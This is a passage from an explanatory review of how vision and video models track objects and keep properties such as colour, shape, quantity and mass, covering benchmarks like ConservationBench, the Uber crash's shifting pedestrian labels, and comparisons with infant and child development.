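A vision-language model then compares the best-scoring proposal with earlier frames and can reject it. TIPO's rule is therefore about parts but relies on what SAM has learned about which shapes usually form one object.

Gardenal and colleagues tested TIPO on 50 videos with 124 assemblies and 132 disassemblies. A prediction counted only if it had the right timing, the right number of objects before and after, and a mask for each object that overlapped the true one by more than half. The main score, F1, combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real changes found. With SAM 2.1 as the tracker, TIPO scored 44.7% and TubeletGraph 12.5%. TubeletGraph can't represent assembly, but it also scored lower on disassemblies alone, with 25.6% to TIPO's 39.8%. When the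 names of the objects and actions also had to be right, TIPO's score fell to 27.1%.

TubeletGraph's score fell from 12.5% to 3.3% when it used SAM 3, a better tracker. The score fell because TubeletGraph looks for a transformation only after the tracker has lost part of the object, and SAM 3 loses less. On its own, SAM 3 had an average mask overlap of 87.9% on these videos, although it keeps no record of what split or joined. A high overlap score is therefore weak evidence that a system has identified what happened to an object.

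An earlier scoring method checked when a change happened and where the resulting pieces were, but failed to check which object they came from. On 108 real transformations, a crude program that reported a change whenever a mask split or two masks overlapped made 900 predictions and scored 13.9%, slightly more than TubeletGraph's 13.0%.

### A pedestrian who kept changing category

A category rule contributed to the failure of an Uber test car's software before a crash on the night of 18 March 2018. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed how the software had classified her.

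| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

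The sensors detected Herzberg in time, and she was walking steadily across the road. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, as if she had only just appeared. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after the changes at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, the software first predicted that she would stay still. A tracker that relied on her path could have predicted that she would cross in front of the car, even if it was just as unsure what she was.

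The crash had other causes besides the lost history. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

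## Which visible properties do models hold fixed: colour, size or shape?

Which visible properties a model holds fixed depends on the kind of model and on the test. Small video generators keep an object's colour and let its shape change, so a red square can turn into a red ball in full view. Vision-language models do best with shape. Across 155 of them, all from 2025 or earlier, average accuracy was 72% on questions about shape and about 59% on questions about colour and size.

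### A red square that turns into a ball

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on a simulated two-dimensional world, which let them control everything the models could learn about movement. In the simplest scenes, a single coloured shape moves sideways at constant speed and is never hidden. The model receives the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to show the object's colour, size, shape and speed, and generates the other 29.

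To find out which properties the models would keep, Kang and colleagues trained them on clips in which two properties always appeared in the same pairings. To compare colour with shape, they used training clips that each showed either a red ball or a blue square. The test clips swapped the pairings and began with a red square or a blue ball.

The model was trained on red balls and blue squares, but never on a moving red square. When given a video of one, it should have continued with the same red square still moving. Instead, immediately after the third frame, it turned the square into a red ball, keeping its colour but changing its shape. It turned blue balls into blue squares in the same way, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 test cases.

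Although no object changed shape in the training clips, the model did not learn to expect objects in general to keep their shape. It predicted that a blue square would stay square, but did not predict that a red one would.

Kang and colleagues compared every pair of four attributes and found that the model preserved them in a consistent order of priority: colour, size, velocity, shape. When two conflicted, the model kept the earlier one and changed the other. For example, after training on small red balls and large blue ones, it kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 test cases.

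These tests used only two extreme values for size and for speed. When Kang and colleagues used a continuous range, models mostly kept both size and speed, even in pairings they had not seen, and a conflict between colour and size changed the size only slightly. Speed still changed to match colour, so a slow blue ball sped up if the blue balls in training had been fast. When every ball was red, so that colour could not conflict with anything, size and speed stayed accurate. The order therefore describes which property changes in a conflict, and a property low in the order may still be stable otherwise.

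### Copying the nearest training clip

Kang and colleagues think the models imitate the most similar training clip instead of applying a general rule. In another experiment that supports this, they trained a model on fast balls moving to the right, and it made slow balls speed up. After they added mirror images of the clips, in which fast balls moved to the left, the model sometimes made a slow ball moving to the right reverse direction, although no ball had done so in training.

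If models copy the most similar clip, the order of attributes depends on what makes clips similar. Kang and colleagues suggest that two clips are more similar when less of the picture would have to change to turn one into the other. By this measure, a red square is closer to a red ball of the same width than to a blue square, because changing the shape alters only the corners, which make up 1 − π/4, or about 21%, of the square's area, while changing the colour alters the whole square.

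One test of this idea used a ring in place of the square. For a red ring to become a red ball, the band has to turn into background and the hole has to fill with red, so changing the shape alters much more of the picture than it does with a square. As the idea predicts, models no longer always kept the colour fixed. Some red rings became red balls and others became blue rings.

The number of pixels changed can't be the whole explanation, however. In the test of colour against size, the balls had a radius of 0.7 or 1.4. A small blue ball that grows to the larger size covers four times the area, so growing changes three pixels for every one that turning red would change. By pixel count, small blue balls should therefore turn red, but they grew instead. Kang and colleagues used pixels only to illustrate the idea. They think the relevant distance is in the compressed code that the generator works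 with, but they didn't measure distances there. They also replaced the network that produces this code with the one from CogVideo, an open video generator. The comparisons they repeated gave the same order, so the order isn't specific to one way of compressing video.

The copying may also reflect limited training more than a fixed limit of such models. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion transformer, the same general type of generator, on pictures that left out some combinations of attributes. It could produce the missing combinations when every training picture had complete and exact labels, but it failed on some of them when the researchers hid each label 10% of the time. Kang and colleagues' models had no labels and had to learn from the frames that colour and shape are separate attributes. But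 Farid and colleagues asked for an object with given attributes, which is easier to specify than an object that stays the same.

More varied training also helped Kang and colleagues' models. In more complex scenes with falling and colliding objects, the share of physically implausible videos for new object combinations fell from 67% to 10% when the researchers raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60. In most of the remaining errors they observed, objects vanished or changed shape.

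### Do larger video models show the same order?

The best later evidence comes from robot videos, and it is consistent with the earlier evidence on colour and shape but not on speed. In *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators graded 30 videos from each of four models, including Happy Horse, a closed commercial system; Wan2.1, an open general-purpose generator; and DreamDojo, a world model for robots. The table gives the percentage of videos in which the annotators saw a clear or severe violation for the object being handled.

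| Model | Colour | Size | Shape | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Horse | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | 40 | 47 | 57 | 37 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 47 | 57 | 67 | 13 |
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 60 | 70 | 87 | 10 |

In every model, colour errors were less common than size errors, and size errors were no more common than shape errors. The individual gaps are small (40% and 47% of 30 videos differ by only two videos), but the pattern repeats across models of very different quality. Speed does not fit Kang and colleagues' order, because speed errors were less common than colour errors in three of the four models. However, the annotators checked only for abrupt jumps in speed, so an object could pass while moving at the wrong speed.

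*Walk through Paintings* (2026) describes a square block that became distorted as a robot handled it. This was not a swap test, and there is a simpler explanation for the trouble with shape. A robot's hand covers parts of an object and turns it around, so the model has to redraw the outline repeatedly while the colour stays much the same.

Colour is not always stable either. *ConsisDrive* (2026) shows a car that changes from black to red in a video from the driving model MagicDrive-V2, and a car that gradually becomes a truck in one from DriveDreamer2. The paper's own model draws each car using information from that car in other frames and ignores the other cars. When the researchers removed this restriction, the colour shifts came back.

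The strongest evidence against colour as the most stable property comes from long videos. *Helios* (2026) reports that generated videos often develop a colour shift that gets worse with length. The model builds each new stretch on its own earlier output, so small errors accumulate. Kang and colleagues' clips last only 3.2 seconds, which may be too short for this to happen. *Helios* also measures colour across whole frames, using quantities such as saturation and average red, green and blue levels. If the entire picture turns orange, a red car may still look red compared with the road.

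### Colour, size and shape constancy in vision-language models

A model can also get a property wrong when only the viewing conditions change. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, using photographs, videos and classic psychology tasks. They report 236 experiments in their summary but 253 in their description of the method. The questions covered cases such as a white wall in coloured light, a distant car and a round plate seen at an angle.

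| Property | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across models | Gain with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 72.3% | 17.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Colour | 58.8% | 18.5 points | 9.9 points |
| Size | 58.4% | 12.3 points | 13.0 points |

Shape's lead over colour and size is far too large to be chance, while colour and size are practically equal. The averages are a poor guide to the best systems, because the 155 models include many small ones. Overall scores ranged from below 20% to above 90%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the top.

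Sun and colleagues suggest that models can judge shape with simple geometric shortcuts, whereas colour and size depend on more of the scene. The light that reaches the camera from a surface is

light = illumination × reflectance

To judge how reflective a surface is, a model has to estimate the illumination from the surroundings, because a surface that reflects 80% of a light of 50 units sends back the same 40 units as one that reflects 40% of a light of 100. Similarly, to judge a car's size, the model has to estimate its distance, because a car four times as far away appears a quarter as wide in the picture.

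But shape is ambiguous in the same way. A round plate tilted by 60 degrees looks half as tall as it is wide, and so does an oval dish seen straight on. Models may do better with shape because they have learned the usual shapes of familiar objects. Nearly all plates are round, so a model can answer "round" correctly without working out the angle, but a wall can be any colour. A matched control with a truly oval dish would show whether models work out the angle or rely on the usual shape. The shape questions may also have been easier, which can't be ruled out because the only measure of each question's difficulty is the accuracy of the same models.

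### Texture and shape in image recognisers

An older line of research asked whether image recognisers name objects by their shape or their surface texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically followed the texture in 70 to 80% of trials. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

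shape bias = correct by shape / (correct by shape + correct by texture)

The shape-bias score ignores pictures that the network names correctly by neither shape nor texture. If a network names 50 of 1,000 pictures by shape and 150 by texture, its shape bias is 25%. A network that names 200 by shape and 600 by texture gets the same score, although it recognises four times as many shapes.

Recent papers give reasons to doubt that the original pictures separate shape from texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the borrowed "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline. *Visual Anagrams* reports that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that removing it from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as special training with restyled pictures did. A higher shape-bias score may therefore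 reflect less prominent texture rather than better handling of shape.

Researchers are still developing training methods to increase shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) models its training on the development of human vision and uses the same score, so the same doubts apply. Because these tests use single pictures, they can show which property a network uses to name an object, but not whether it predicts that the property will last.

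### When people change their clothes

Person re-identification systems match pictures of the same person taken by different cameras or at different times. If each person wears the same clothes throughout the training data, clothing colour is an excellent clue, and a system that learns to use it in effect treats the colour as fixed. This assumption fails when someone returns in a different coat.

PRCC, a widely used image dataset, has separate tests for recognising people in the same clothes and in different clothes. *MINER* (2026) reports that seven methods ranked the right person first every time when the clothes were the same. When the clothes changed, a baseline system in *DIFFER* (2025) did so only 65.1% of the time. The 35-point gap is between different systems, so it is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy any one system would lose.

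*SCORE* (2026) describes several remedies:

- Labels for the clothes let researchers train a system to rely on them less.
- Masking software removes the clothes from the training pictures.
- The system uses a person's outline or way of walking as an additional clue.
- Random changes to the colour and texture of clothes in training break the link between a person and an outfit.

*DIFFER* tries to separate a person's identity from clothing and other temporary features. This raised accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5% on the PRCC dataset and from 54.6% to 58.2% on LTCC, so most of the errors remained. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) goes further and uses only the movement of a person's skeleton. It outperformed the systems it was compared with on people who had changed clothes. InsightFace did best when the test also included people in the same clothes,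 but lost accuracy when everyone had changed.

Ignoring clothes altogether often discards useful information, though how useful it is depends on the time between sightings. Suppose that 5% of people wear red coats, that the person being sought was wearing one, and that anyone who changes coats picks the next one at random. The table uses invented chances of keeping the same coat to show how the colour of the next coat should change the odds that its wearer is the same person.

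| Time between sightings | Chance of the same coat | Next coat is red | Next coat is another colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 99% | Odds × 20 | Odds × 0.01 |
| One day | 20% | Odds × 4.8 | Odds × 0.8 |

After two minutes, a different coat almost rules out a match. After a day, a different coat means very little, but the same red coat is still fairly good evidence that it is the same person. A system that ignores colour can't use either fact, while one that always requires the same colour makes serious errors on the second day. Ignoring colour may reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. *MINER* trains its system to disregard clothing, yet on an LTCC test of ordinary matching it ranked the right person first 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the next best system.

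### What random recolouring teaches a network

Engineers often make a network insensitive to colour by recolouring its training pictures at random. If red, blue and purple apples all have the label "apple", colour no longer helps to predict the label. Some methods use no labels and instead train the network to produce the same features for two differently coloured copies of a picture.

A simplified case shows why this removes colour. Suppose one of the network's features is

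F = s + w·c

where s depends on the object's shape, c is a number for its colour, and w is the weight the network gives to colour. Two random recolourings produce colours c₁ and c₂ but leave s alone. If training penalises the squared difference between the two features, the penalty is

(F₁ − F₂)² = w²(c₁ − c₂)²

This is zero for every pair of colours only if w is zero. The feature then contains no information about colour. Like the outline sorter described earlier, a network with only such features can't predict that a ball will stay red.

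For a model that predicts video, the effect of recolouring should depend on how engineers apply it. If they recolour each frame separately, a ball may be red in one frame and green in the next, so the model learns that colour is unpredictable. If they give a whole clip the same new colour, the ball stays green throughout. The clips then show many colours, all of which last, which gives the model the evidence it needs to learn that colour persists. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, recolouring whole clips would also have produced red squares and blue balls, removing the conflict between colour and shape.

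Their mirrored clips are a reason for caution, though. The ball in each of those clips also kept moving in one direction, yet the model still made slow balls turn around. Even if a property lasts in every training clip, the model may not preserve it in tests with speeds, sizes or colours outside the range of those clips.

### How do these orders compare with the infant order?

The order of features in Kang and colleagues' generators looks almost like the reverse of the order in which infants begin to use them, but the tests used to establish the two orders measure different things.

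| Who or what | What the test measures | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' generators | Which attribute stays when two conflict | Colour, size, velocity, shape |
| Yang and colleagues' four video models | How rarely an attribute visibly goes wrong | Colour, size, shape |
| Sun and colleagues' vision-language models | Correct answers despite a change in viewing conditions | Shape, then colour and size about equal |
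| Wilcox's infants | Age at which a difference suggests two objects | Shape and size, then pattern, then colour |

Infants who don't yet use colour to count balls may still expect each ball to keep its colour. A generator that turns a red square into a red ball is a different case, because it changes an object that was in view the whole time. These results therefore don't show that colour is more permanent for machines and shape more permanent for infants.

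The orders might differ because colour matters more for reproducing a picture than for predicting events. Wilcox proposed that infants use size and shape first because these help to predict events, and infants did use colour earlier once it helped in the same way. A generator learns by reproducing a picture, and the wrong colour usually spoils more of the picture than a slightly wrong outline. If so, shape might rank higher in a model that predicts something other than the picture itself. V-JEPA, which predicts features, gained from training on shape constancy and not on colour constancy, but those results come from two different benchmarks.

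Sun and colleagues say that infants, like their models, acquire shape constancy before colour and size constancy, but they cite no infant research for this. Even if they are right, the match would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because the models show only that shape comes first of the three, and two unrelated rankings would agree on that one time in three. Wilcox's results don't support the parallel either, since infants used size as early as shape, whereas size was as hard as colour for the models.

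## Do vision-language models know which quantities survive a change of form?

Most vision-language models do not reliably tell whether a quantity has stayed the same after a change of form. When someone pours, spreads or reshapes something, the models tend to answer that the amount is the same, even if some of it is missing. On a benchmark published in 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 94% of the items in which the quantity stayed the same, but only 44% of those in which it changed. People correctly judged 98% of both. These tests change the object itself, whereas the tests of perceptual constancy change the light or the angle.

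### Piaget's conservation tasks

In Piaget's tasks, a child agrees that two quantities are equal, the experimenter changes the form of one, and the child judges them again. *Cognitive Development* (Gelman, 1978) describes the number task, in which the child sees two matching rows, such as 10 red checkers above 10 blue ones. Both 5- and 8-year-olds usually agree that the rows have the same number. After the experimenter spreads out one row, children younger than 6 or 7 tend to say that the longer row has more, according to *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain*.

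The other tasks work the same way. For length, the experimenter moves one of two equal sticks so that their ends no longer line up. For amount of substance, the experimenter reshapes one of two equal balls of modelling clay and asks the child to compare them again. For volume, the experimenter pours the liquid from one of two identical glasses into a narrower one, where it stands higher. *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children* also asked children to explain their answers, which helps separate reasoning from lucky guesses.

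Children generally fail conservation tasks before the age of 5 to 7 and become proficient after 7 or 8, according to the summary of research in *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024). They tend to pass number and length tasks first and volume tasks later.

*Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* lists three reasons Piaget recognised that a child could give for the right answer. The child could say that nobody added or removed any of the checkers (identity), that the longer row has wider gaps (compensation), or that someone could push the row back together (reversibility). Piaget thought that younger children fail because they don't yet understand that the change can be undone. A later explanation is that longer rows usually contain more things, and a child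 has to suppress this rule of thumb to answer correctly.

### Did the experimenter mislead the children?

The main criticism is that the procedure itself suggests the wrong answer. An adult asks a question, deliberately moves the checkers, and asks the same question again. A child may reasonably conclude that the move mattered or that the first answer was wrong. *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) argues that a repeated question can change a child's belief if the child expects the adult to know the answer.

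James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this criticism in 1974 by having a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the row, so that the change looked like an accident. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* reports that more children then said the number was the same, although the rearrangement and the question were the same as in the usual test. A later filmed demonstration for JoVE used the same idea with 20 children aged 4 to 6. They answered correctly 12% of the time when the experimenter moved the objects on purpose and 62% when the bear did. *Conservation without Conversation Revisited* (Wheldall and Benner, 1993) describes earlier experiments in which more young children recognized that the amount of liquid stayed the same when the test didn't depend on words.

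The experimenter's intent can't explain every error, since 38% of the answers in the accidental version were still wrong. The teddy may also make the task too easy. A child who watches the teddy and ignores the row will repeat the earlier answer, which is still correct. Having the teddy sometimes remove a checker would identify these children, because their repeated answer would then be wrong.

*Algebraic reasoning in 3- to 5-year-olds* (Cheung and Le Corre, 2015) included real changes in number. Children saw 2 or 15 objects, which they weren't allowed to count. The experimenter added one, removed one, moved one, or took one away and put it back, and then asked once whether there were more. With 15 objects, 5-year-olds gave the right answer 79% of the time and distinguished all four actions. Children of 3 and 4 were at chance. They answered "more" 50 to 70% of the time when an object had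 only been moved, and about 80% of the time when one had been taken away and put back.

Nobody repeated the question, so repetition can't have caused these errors. The experimenter's apparent intent might have caused them, because one puppet had just asked for more objects and another had promised to help. The 5-year-olds' success suggests that children know what changes the number of objects before they can reliably pass Piaget's version of the task, which adds a misleadingly long row and a puzzling second question.

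### A test in which "the same" was always right

In 2024, Luo and colleagues gave five vision-language models Piaget's tasks as sets of three pictures, showing the scene before, during and after the change. GPT-4o got 97% right, but 31% when it was given only a final picture and had to compare the number or length of the objects. They concluded that models understand that a change can be reversed but lack a basic grasp of more and less.

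However, the 97% doesn't show that GPT-4o understood reversibility. The quantity never changed in the three-picture tasks, so a program that always answered "the same" would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's errors on single pictures also suggest that it wasn't comparing the rows accurately. In the 95 tasks designed to mislead people who judge by length, it chose the more tightly packed row whenever it was wrong about number, whereas children who fail usually choose the longer row.

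Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) added the missing controls in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. Their benchmark, ConservationBench, pairs each of 192 videos in which the quantity stays the same with a control in which it changes. There are 48 pairs for each of the four quantities.

| Quantity | Conserving video | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Someone spreads out one of two rows of coins | They also add a coin to that row |
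| Length | Someone moves one of two equal straws | They also change its length, using an extendable straw |
| Volume | Someone pours all the liquid into a glass of another shape | They leave much of it in the first glass |
| Amount of playdough | Someone reshapes a lump | They keep much of it in their hand |

Models received between 3 and 16 frames from each video and chose one of three answers, such as "the upper row has more", "the lower row has more" or "they are the same". Each item had 60 versions, which combined five frame counts, three ways of selecting frames and four wordings, for a total of 23,040 questions. Six people answered a sample of 864 questions and got 98% right.

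### What counts as chance?

The 112 models' average accuracy across conserving videos and controls ranged from 20% to 69%. Luo and colleagues compare these averages with 33%, the expected score for random choices among three answers. They also use 33% as the chance level for getting both videos in a pair right, but the correct figure is 11%, because independent guesses have a one in three chance of being right on each video.

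The table shows the scores, in per cent, of three strategies that ignore the video.

| Strategy | Conserving | Controls | Average | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 33 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Always answer "the same" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Answer "the same" at random half the time, otherwise guess the direction perfectly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The last strategy is more plausible than it looks, because some of the material stays behind in every volume and playdough control, so "less" is always the right direction.

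A program that answers "the same" equally often whether or not the quantity changed cannot average more than 50%, because each percentage point it gains on conserving videos lowers its maximum possible score on the controls by a point. An average well above 50% is therefore evidence that a model distinguishes the two kinds of video, but an average of 45% is not, even though it is above 33%.

| Viewer | Conserving | Controls | Average | Pairs |
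|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 44 | 69 | 41 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 83 | 46 | 65 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 36 | 64 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 65 | 52 | 58 | 31 |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96 | 2 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus | 1 | 52 | 26 | 0 |

Only 19 of the 112 models averaged more than 50%, some by a fraction of a point. The rest would have done better by always answering "the same". InternVL3.5-1B almost did this, and it scored higher on conserving videos than Gemini 2.5 Pro. LLaVA-1.6 averaged the same as random guessing but never got both videos in a pair right, which would happen if it always chose the same letter and the answer options were in the same order for both videos.

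The leading models did clearly better than this. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "the same" for 94% of conserving videos and for at most 56% of controls, so its answer often depended on what it saw. The paper reports that only three models beat chance on pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When chance is set at the correct figure of 11%, 27 models beat it. The title's claim that these models "cannot" reason about physical transformations is therefore too strong for the best of them, although getting more than half of the controls wrong would be a serious fault in a robot that pours drinks.

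Across the 112 models, those with higher accuracy on conserving videos tended to have lower accuracy on controls (correlation −0.51). Most of the models lean towards answering "the same", but a few, such as InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus, lean the other way. Differences in how often models answer "the same" would produce this kind of correlation even if all the models understood the videos equally well. The correlation describes differences between models, so it doesn't mean that improving a model on one kind of video must make it worse on the other.

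### The lean towards "the same" comes from language

To find out where the bias comes from, Luo and colleagues asked 62 of the models the same questions with blank white images in place of the frames, and then with no images. An unbiased model would choose each of the three answers about a third of the time. The table groups the items by the answer a model gave with the real frames, and shows how often it answered "the same" without them.

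| Answer with the real frames | "The same" with blank images | "The same" with text only |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 85.7% | 73.7% |
| More | 71.5% | 69.1% |
| Less | 75.4% | 68.2% |

Since the images were blank, the wording of the question must have produced most of these answers. The models that did best on conserving videos also tended to answer "the same" more often with blank images. This relationship remained when the researchers repeated the test on ten models and added "I don't know" as an option.

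Luo and colleagues also argue that real images make the models worse, comparing the 85.7% with an accuracy of about 60% on real conserving videos. But their discussion treats the rows of this table as the correct answers, while their caption describes them as the models' earlier answers. The caption must be right, because with blank images a conserving item and its control become the same question, so grouping items by the correct answer couldn't produce a gap of more than 10 points between "the same" and both of the other rows. The 85.7% therefore covers only items for which the model had already answered "the same". Over all items, the share must lie between 71.5% and 85.7%. That is still above 60%, so real frames did make models less likely to give the right answer on conserving videos, but by less than the paper suggests.

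The direction of the bias also depends on the wording. In a further experiment with 12 models, the researchers replaced the frames with a written description of each video. The models still mostly answered "the same" for coins and straws. For liquid and playdough, they switched to answering that the amount had changed, and got only 1% and 4% right on items where it had not. A description that emphasizes the lower level in a wider glass might suggest a loss, much as the sight of it misleads a young child. These models therefore do not hold a general belief that quantities last.

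### More frames, different wording and larger models

Giving models more frames did not reliably help. For coins and straws, the number of frames made no significant difference. For liquid and playdough, the only significant difference was that 7 frames worked better than 9. For these two materials, frames that people had picked as the important moments worked worse than frames taken at regular intervals.

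Asking a model to first describe what happened and then answer lowered accuracy for coins and straws. Telling it that the images showed a continuous process helped slightly. Neither prompt made a significant difference for liquid and playdough. These results fit Liu and Lee's finding that written steps helped with the shell game only when the steps recorded exact positions.

Luo and colleagues also explained the task to 12 models, in case the models had misunderstood it. Accuracy on the controls was then between 1% and 13%, depending on the quantity. However, the explanation defined conservation as the understanding that "physical quantities remain invariant under transformation", which is close to an instruction to answer "the same". The explanation may itself have misled the models, so this experiment can't rule out a misunderstanding.

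Larger models did somewhat better on the controls. Among models with 1 billion to 76 billion parameters, size accounted for 24% of the variation in accuracy on controls and 2% on conserving videos. A modest improvement in noticing real changes explains both results better than the paper's interpretation, which is a bias towards answering that the quantity changed that grows with model size. Such a bias should also have made larger models worse on conserving videos, and there is no sign that it did.

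### Do the models fail to follow the change, or fail to look?

Luo and colleagues think that the models can't combine what they see over time into a lasting record of the object. As evidence, they point to the internal workings of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "the same" on a control, its later layers gave more weight to the first frame, and less to the following ones, than when it was right. It was also more confident in these wrong answers than in its correct ones on controls. A model that relies on the first frame would miss a change, much like a program that pastes in an old view. But this evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers did not alter its attention to see whether its answers would improve.

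The results for coins suggest a simpler problem than memory. Models could answer the number question by counting the coins in the last frame, so the number controls should be the easiest if memory were the main difficulty. Yet with the added explanation, models got 1% of them right, compared with 13% of the liquid controls. Cosmos Reason, an Nvidia model with extra training in physical common sense, got 0.3% of the number controls and 23% of the volume controls right. These models seem to have either answered the number question from its wording without counting or counted badly.

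Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in another way in a control where some of the liquid stayed in the first glass. It wrote that both glasses contained liquid at the end, "suggesting the original liquid was divided between them". It follows that the second glass held less than the first had held originally. Instead, the model compared the levels, described them as about equal, and answered that the amount was the same. Luo and colleagues cite this as a failure to represent the pouring as a continuous process, but the model had described the outcome correctly and didn't use that description to reach its answer.

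### Would training on these tasks help?

Luo and colleagues claim that fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) is unlikely to solve the underlying problem. They argue that people find these judgments intuitive, so a model shouldn't need special training to make them. That counts against a model that needs the training, but it doesn't show that the training would fail. They did not fine-tune any model on conservation tasks. Their closest evidence comes from Cosmos Reason, which was trained on physical common sense in general.

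In the shell game, a little training was enough for Molmo2, which could already track objects, but much more training did not help Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Whether training works may depend on whether the model already extracts the relevant information. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to do so at least some of the time, which makes it a better candidate for training than a model that ignores the coins.

Training a model only on videos in which the quantity stays the same would reward it for always answering "the same", so the examples would also need to include controls in which the quantity changes. Even then, the model might learn only that liquid left in the first glass means "less". To find out whether it had learned anything more general, researchers could train it on coins and straws and test it on liquid and playdough, including controls in which someone adds material.

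There seem to be no published ConservationBench results for models released in 2026. The best models in the paper are from 2025. They outperformed smaller models, so their successors may not fail in the same way.

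## Do models carry over properties that cannot be seen, such as mass?

There is little evidence that models carry over properties such as mass. The internal features of video models often contain information about an object's mass, but in most experiments the researchers supply the part of the system that stores this information and uses it later. The closest test of whether a model retains an inferred mass after the object has been out of sight has only 32 pairs of clips. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 got both clips right in seven pairs.

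### One collision, then another

A ball's colour is visible in every frame that shows the ball, so a system that loses the colour can read it again. Mass is harder to carry over because the system has to infer it from one event, attach it to the right ball and use it in a later event.

Suppose ball A rolls at 2 m/s into ball B, which is at rest. Afterwards A continues at 0.5 m/s and B leaves at 2 m/s. Total momentum (mass times velocity) is the same before and after, so

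2·m_A = 0.5·m_A + 2·m_B

m_A / m_B = 2 / (2 − 0.5) = 1.33

A is therefore a third heavier than B. The speeds also show how bouncy the collision was, since the balls approached each other at 2 m/s and separated at 1.5 m/s, a ratio of 0.75. The speeds don't show either ball's mass in kilograms, because the video would look the same if both balls were ten times heavier.

Now a screen hides both balls. When the screen lifts, A is at rest and B rolls into A at 2 m/s. The table gives the speeds a system should predict, depending on what it has kept from the first collision.

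| What the system uses | B afterwards | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The right mass ratio | 0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Equal masses, because it has forgotten the ratio | 0.25 m/s | 1.75 m/s |
| The right ratio, attached to the wrong balls | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |

If a model does not retain the masses, each predicted speed changes by only 0.25 m/s. A good test therefore needs a larger difference in mass, or a scene where a small change in speed changes the outcome.

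### What infants and children know about weight

The infants who watched cylinders roll into a toy bug had already handled the cylinders, so they didn't have to infer weight from the collision alone. Infants can also judge an object's weight from how far it compresses what it rests on, according to *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight*.

*Preschool physics* reports that three-year-olds expect a heavy object, but not a light one, to make a foam rubber bridge collapse. It adds that nobody has established when children can consistently use weight to make things happen. *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* notes that by the age of five, children can judge an object's weight by watching someone lift and carry it. These findings concern how children infer weight and provide little evidence about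 how long they remember it once the object is hidden.

Children understand that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay before they understand that it doesn't change the weight. Piaget put the gap at a couple of years, with children understanding weight at about 9 or 10. That age may be too high, for the same reasons as with his other conservation tasks. ConservationBench doesn't include weight, so it can't be used to compare machines with children on this.

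### Tests that show a property first

In *ComPhy*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2022) showed models four short reference clips in which objects collided with, attracted or repelled one another. They then showed a longer clip of the same objects and asked questions about it. Each object was heavy or light, and some had an electric charge, but neither property could be inferred from colour, shape or material. The questions were about the objects themselves (factual), what would happen next (predictive), or what would have happened if an object had had a different mass or charge (counterfactual). The table shows accuracy in per cent, with each answer option counted separately for predictive and counterfactual questions.

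| Viewer | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| ALOE, without reference clips | 54.3 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| ALOE, with reference clips | 57.7 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
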